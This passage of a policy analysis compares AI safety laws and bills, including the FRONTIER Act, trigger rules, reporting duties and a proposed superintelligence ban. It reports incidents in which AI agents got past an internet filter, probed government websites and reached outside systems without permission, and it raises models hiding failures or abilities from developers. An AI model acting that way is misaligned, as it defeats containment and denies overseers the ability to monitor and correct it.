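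In February 2025 they rated seven jurisdictions. The European Union had fully adopted nine of the objectives and partly adopted five. Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one, the government institute. By December 2026 neither national legislature had added to that. A proposed American rule on reporting models and computing power was based on an executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed another order, which set up voluntary vetting of advanced models, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*.

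American states have moved further. The table rates California's laws and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, on roughly the same scale. The ratings for the EU and China date from February 2025, except that China now gets credit for incident reports because a later study found that it required them.

| Objective | EU | China | California | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
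| Government institute | Yes | Partial (proposed) | No | Yes |
| Registration of models | Yes | Yes | No | Partial: companies only |
| Intended uses and basic facts | Yes | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Internal risk assessments | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Outside risk assessments | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes, for the largest developers |
| Plans to reduce risks | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes |
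| Monitoring after release | Yes | No | No | Partial |
| Security measures | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Use of computing power | Partial | No | No | No |
| Shutdown procedures | Partial | No | No | No |
| Access to the documents | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Comparison in court | No | No | No | No |
| Labels on AI content | Partial | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
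| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes, but narrow | Yes |

A "yes" means that the law contains the duty, even if the duty works poorly. LawAI found, for example, that the EU's incident duty leaves out much of what happened in 2026.

The American bill lacks whistleblower protection, which is odd because the June draft included it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill lets any member of the public send the government a confidential incident report. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, points out that an employee could use this channel and then lose her job. This gap is serious because so much of the evidence about agents sits in company logs.

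### How far the two camps have converged

In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues, whose earlier article had called for a high evidentiary standard, published a follow-up in Science. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used demands for evidence to prevent action. They judged that scams, biased decisions and privacy violations were already causing harm, but that the evidence on weapons, AI-enabled hacking, large job losses and loss of control was only partial. They concluded that policymakers should respond to disagreement about this second group of risks by speeding up the search for evidence.

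Their proposals overlap heavily with the 15 objectives. Both camps want models tested before release, harm monitored afterwards, and more disclosure by large developers. By September 2026 this agreement had reached Congress, where Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

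Researchers who want to know whether criminals could misuse a model have to try to get past its safeguards, which most developers' terms of service forbid. Bommasani and colleagues, from the evidence camp, want the law to protect researchers who do this in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. Casper and colleagues ask only that companies document whatever protection they offer.

The remaining disagreements are these:

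- **Compulsion.** Bommasani and colleagues would require disclosure but only "incentivize" testing before release. Casper and colleagues would let governments require risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders.
- **Thresholds.** Bommasani and colleagues warn against relying entirely on computing power or cost to decide who is covered. Casper and colleagues accept such thresholds for process rules.
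- **Marginal risk.** Bommasani and colleagues still want research to concentrate on what AI adds to existing dangers. The 15 objectives apply whatever the risk turns out to be.
- **Courts.** Only Casper and colleagues want judges to compare companies' documents.

The dispute over marginal risk matters less than it did in 2024. A government can collect incident reports before it knows how much of the danger is new, and the reports would help it find out. The dispute will matter again when someone proposes a substantive rule.

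### What reporting duties cost and what they miss

Paperwork takes money and engineers' time. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation costs far less than restrictions, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed to the most burdensome measures on the list, such as risk assessments. At the earlier illustrative figure of $10 million a year, compliance would cost $30 million over three years. A developer that the FRONTIER Act classes as large must have spent at least $1 billion on AI in that time, so compliance would cost at most 3 per cent of its AI spending.

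Industry estimates of the cost of regulation are much higher, but they don't measure the cost of filing reports. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, not just reporting requirements.

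A sceptic can also cite existing commitments against such a law, arguing that if companies already assess their models' risks, requiring them to do so will achieve little. The best answer is that a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient, but is bound by a statute until legislators amend or repeal it.

Some opponents fear that reporting duties will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues agree that this might happen, but argue that officials would still have to decide to go further, and would do so because the reports had persuaded them. They add that it would be strange to protect a democratic society from information about the products it uses.

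This answer is sound if the information is balanced. An agency that collects only reports of failures may overreact to them. Two hundred break-ins in a year might alarm legislators, but if agents ran ten million sessions, the rate was one in 50,000. The number of reports may also double because companies have started looking harder. Developers should therefore report how much people use their models and how often the models misbehave. The objective on monitoring after release would include usage data, but the FRONTIER Act mostly leaves it out.

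Evidence is worthless if nobody acts on it, as the accident at Three Mile Island and OpenAI's response to the June alarm showed. The FRONTIER Act would require an official to review every incident report from a developer, but not to act on it. In the example with the $4 billion reports, a government should pay nothing for them if it would behave the same way whatever it read.

Casper and colleagues offer a partial reply by arguing that documents can change what companies do even if regulators ignore them. An engineer who has to write down a danger, in a file that a court may later read, gives her employer a reason to fix it. They call this the "7D effect", short for the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds". It depends on a company expecting to face a court, so it should work for fraud and break-ins, but it is much weaker for a disaster that would bankrupt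 the company or leave no functioning courts.

A single catastrophic event is the hardest case for rules of this kind. Disclosure can help if smaller failures come first. In the earlier example, the chance of a catastrophe before any visible warning was about 9 per cent when 90 per cent of small failures stayed hidden. If reporting duties cut the hidden share to 50 per cent, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. But a warning helps only if someone can stop the model and does so in time. If the first failure is the catastrophe, or if the model hides its failures from its developer too, the reports will arrive too late or contain nothing useful. An advocate of precaution whose main fear is extinction therefore needs more than process rules.

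### Trigger rules

A trigger rule is agreed before the evidence arrives and specifies a measurement, a threshold and a consequence. For example, if a laboratory trial showed that a model doubled novices' success at growing a virus, its developer would have to restrict access to it. Such a rule is appealing because people can agree on it while disagreeing about whether any model will ever reach the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues recommend such rules in their Science article, noting that governments already use them in fiscal and climate policy. A sceptic who is sure that no model will reach the threshold loses little by accepting the rule, apart from the cost of the tests.

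The capability level at which developers must stop has to be below the dangerous level, because models improve between tests. Suppose developers test every three months and need another month to respond, and capability doubles every four months. A model that barely passes one test could be twice as capable by the time developers act on the next, so the level should be half of what would be dangerous. Developers would sometimes have to stop earlier than necessary, and those stops would count as false alarms.

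OpenAI and Anthropic adopted voluntary trigger rules in 2023, and events tested those rules in 2026. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level.

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra and paused some internal work in August while still unsure whether the model had reached that level. To its credit, it acted on weaker evidence than its own rule required. But the same company decided whether Astra had reached the level, wrote the safeguards once it needed them, and judged them sufficient. A rule that leaves the safeguards to be written later commits a company to less than it appears to.

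No published threshold triggered the other pauses that year. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. A published trigger would have made clear which event caused the pause, and outsiders could have checked whether the conditions for restarting had been met.

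Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for a model's capabilities, but it removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now centres on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, so Anthropic in effect replaced a trigger rule with a set of process rules.

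The exception makes some sense, since a careful company that stops alone may lose the lead to a careless one. But it applies when companies are racing one another, which is also when they are most likely to reach a dangerous level. Anthropic later paused some risky training and postponed its next model, so it can still stop when it chooses. The two companies' record suggests that voluntary triggers may prompt some caution, but that outsiders cannot rely on them. A statute would at least bind a company's domestic rivals too, which would remove much of the reason for the exception.

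### The FRONTIER Act's reports and halt power

The FRONTIER Act would combine reporting duties with a trigger that the government controls. The duties grow with the size of the developer, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. The largest, which have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, would need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

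"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. This standard is close to the break-even test, but the bill does not specify how verifiers should estimate a probability that experts dispute. Verifiers would have to send their findings to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold an unfavorable report.

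The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control would both count, even if nobody was hurt. This is a large improvement on California's SB 53. The bill does not define "loss of control", but if the term includes agents that reach the internet against instructions, OpenAI would have had to report what one of its teams saw in late May 2026, about six weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

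However, the 72 hours begin only when the developer knows enough to believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI discovered most of its agents' June incidents in August or later, and a company that never searched its logs might have nothing to report. The audits are supposed to prevent this, but they would mainly check whether a company had followed its own framework. The public would also learn less than Bommasani and colleagues want, because the government's yearly summary of incidents would be anonymized and aggregated.

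The commerce secretary could use the halt power before anyone is hurt. The secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines with the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53. A preliminary order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. If the developer objected, the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

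These limits protect developers from a hasty or vindictive official. But a grave danger that is not yet imminent would trigger nothing, and the imminent stage might be very short for a model that improves itself or hides its abilities. Officials could raise the size thresholds by regulation but not lower them, which would be a problem if dangerous models become cheaper to build.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the bill's trigger might not have covered that attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders. The attack began inside a test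 and involved an unreleased model.

Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act. The version she outlined in November would leave stricter state laws in force. It would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

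### A ban that does not wait for evidence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to prohibit that kind of self-improvement instead of auditing it. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban building any AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

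| | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| What allows the government to stop a model | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The ban and pause would apply without any finding |
| What happens if officials do nothing | Development continues | Advanced development stays paused |
| Approval before release | Not required | Required for advanced systems |
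| How long a stop lasts | 45 or 90 days, renewable | Until rules exist; permanently for superintelligence |
| Heaviest penalties | $10 million a day, and prosecution for wilful violations | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |

The bills differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. An understaffed commerce department would miss dangers, whereas an understaffed AI department would hold up useful models indefinitely. Someone choosing between them should consider which failure is more likely and which would be worse, as well as how dangerous AI is.

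As evidence, Sanders's office pointed to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had reached outside systems without permission. It also said no company had taken "meaningful steps" to back up its promises to pause, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. OpenAI's August pauses make that an overstatement. The break-ins are good evidence that developers cannot reliably contain their agents, and would support strict rules on testing. They are much weaker evidence for a permanent ban, which has to rest on the single-event argument and a judgement that superintelligence would probably be uncontrollable or is not worth the risk.

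Neither bill is likely to become law soon in its present form. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks, but predicts that divided government will make the timing uncertain. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 but will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. In September Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

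Even a ban on superintelligent AI would need process rules, because officials would have to determine which models it covers. Descriptions of the bill differ on whether an AI would have to exceed human abilities or only match them. If matching them is enough, developers and officials could disagree about whether some existing models already qualify. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* lists monitoring frontier systems for dangerous capabilities among the new department's duties. For this, the department's inspectors would need to know who is training which models, how much computing power they use and how the models perform in tests. The 15 objectives would require companies to document much of this information.
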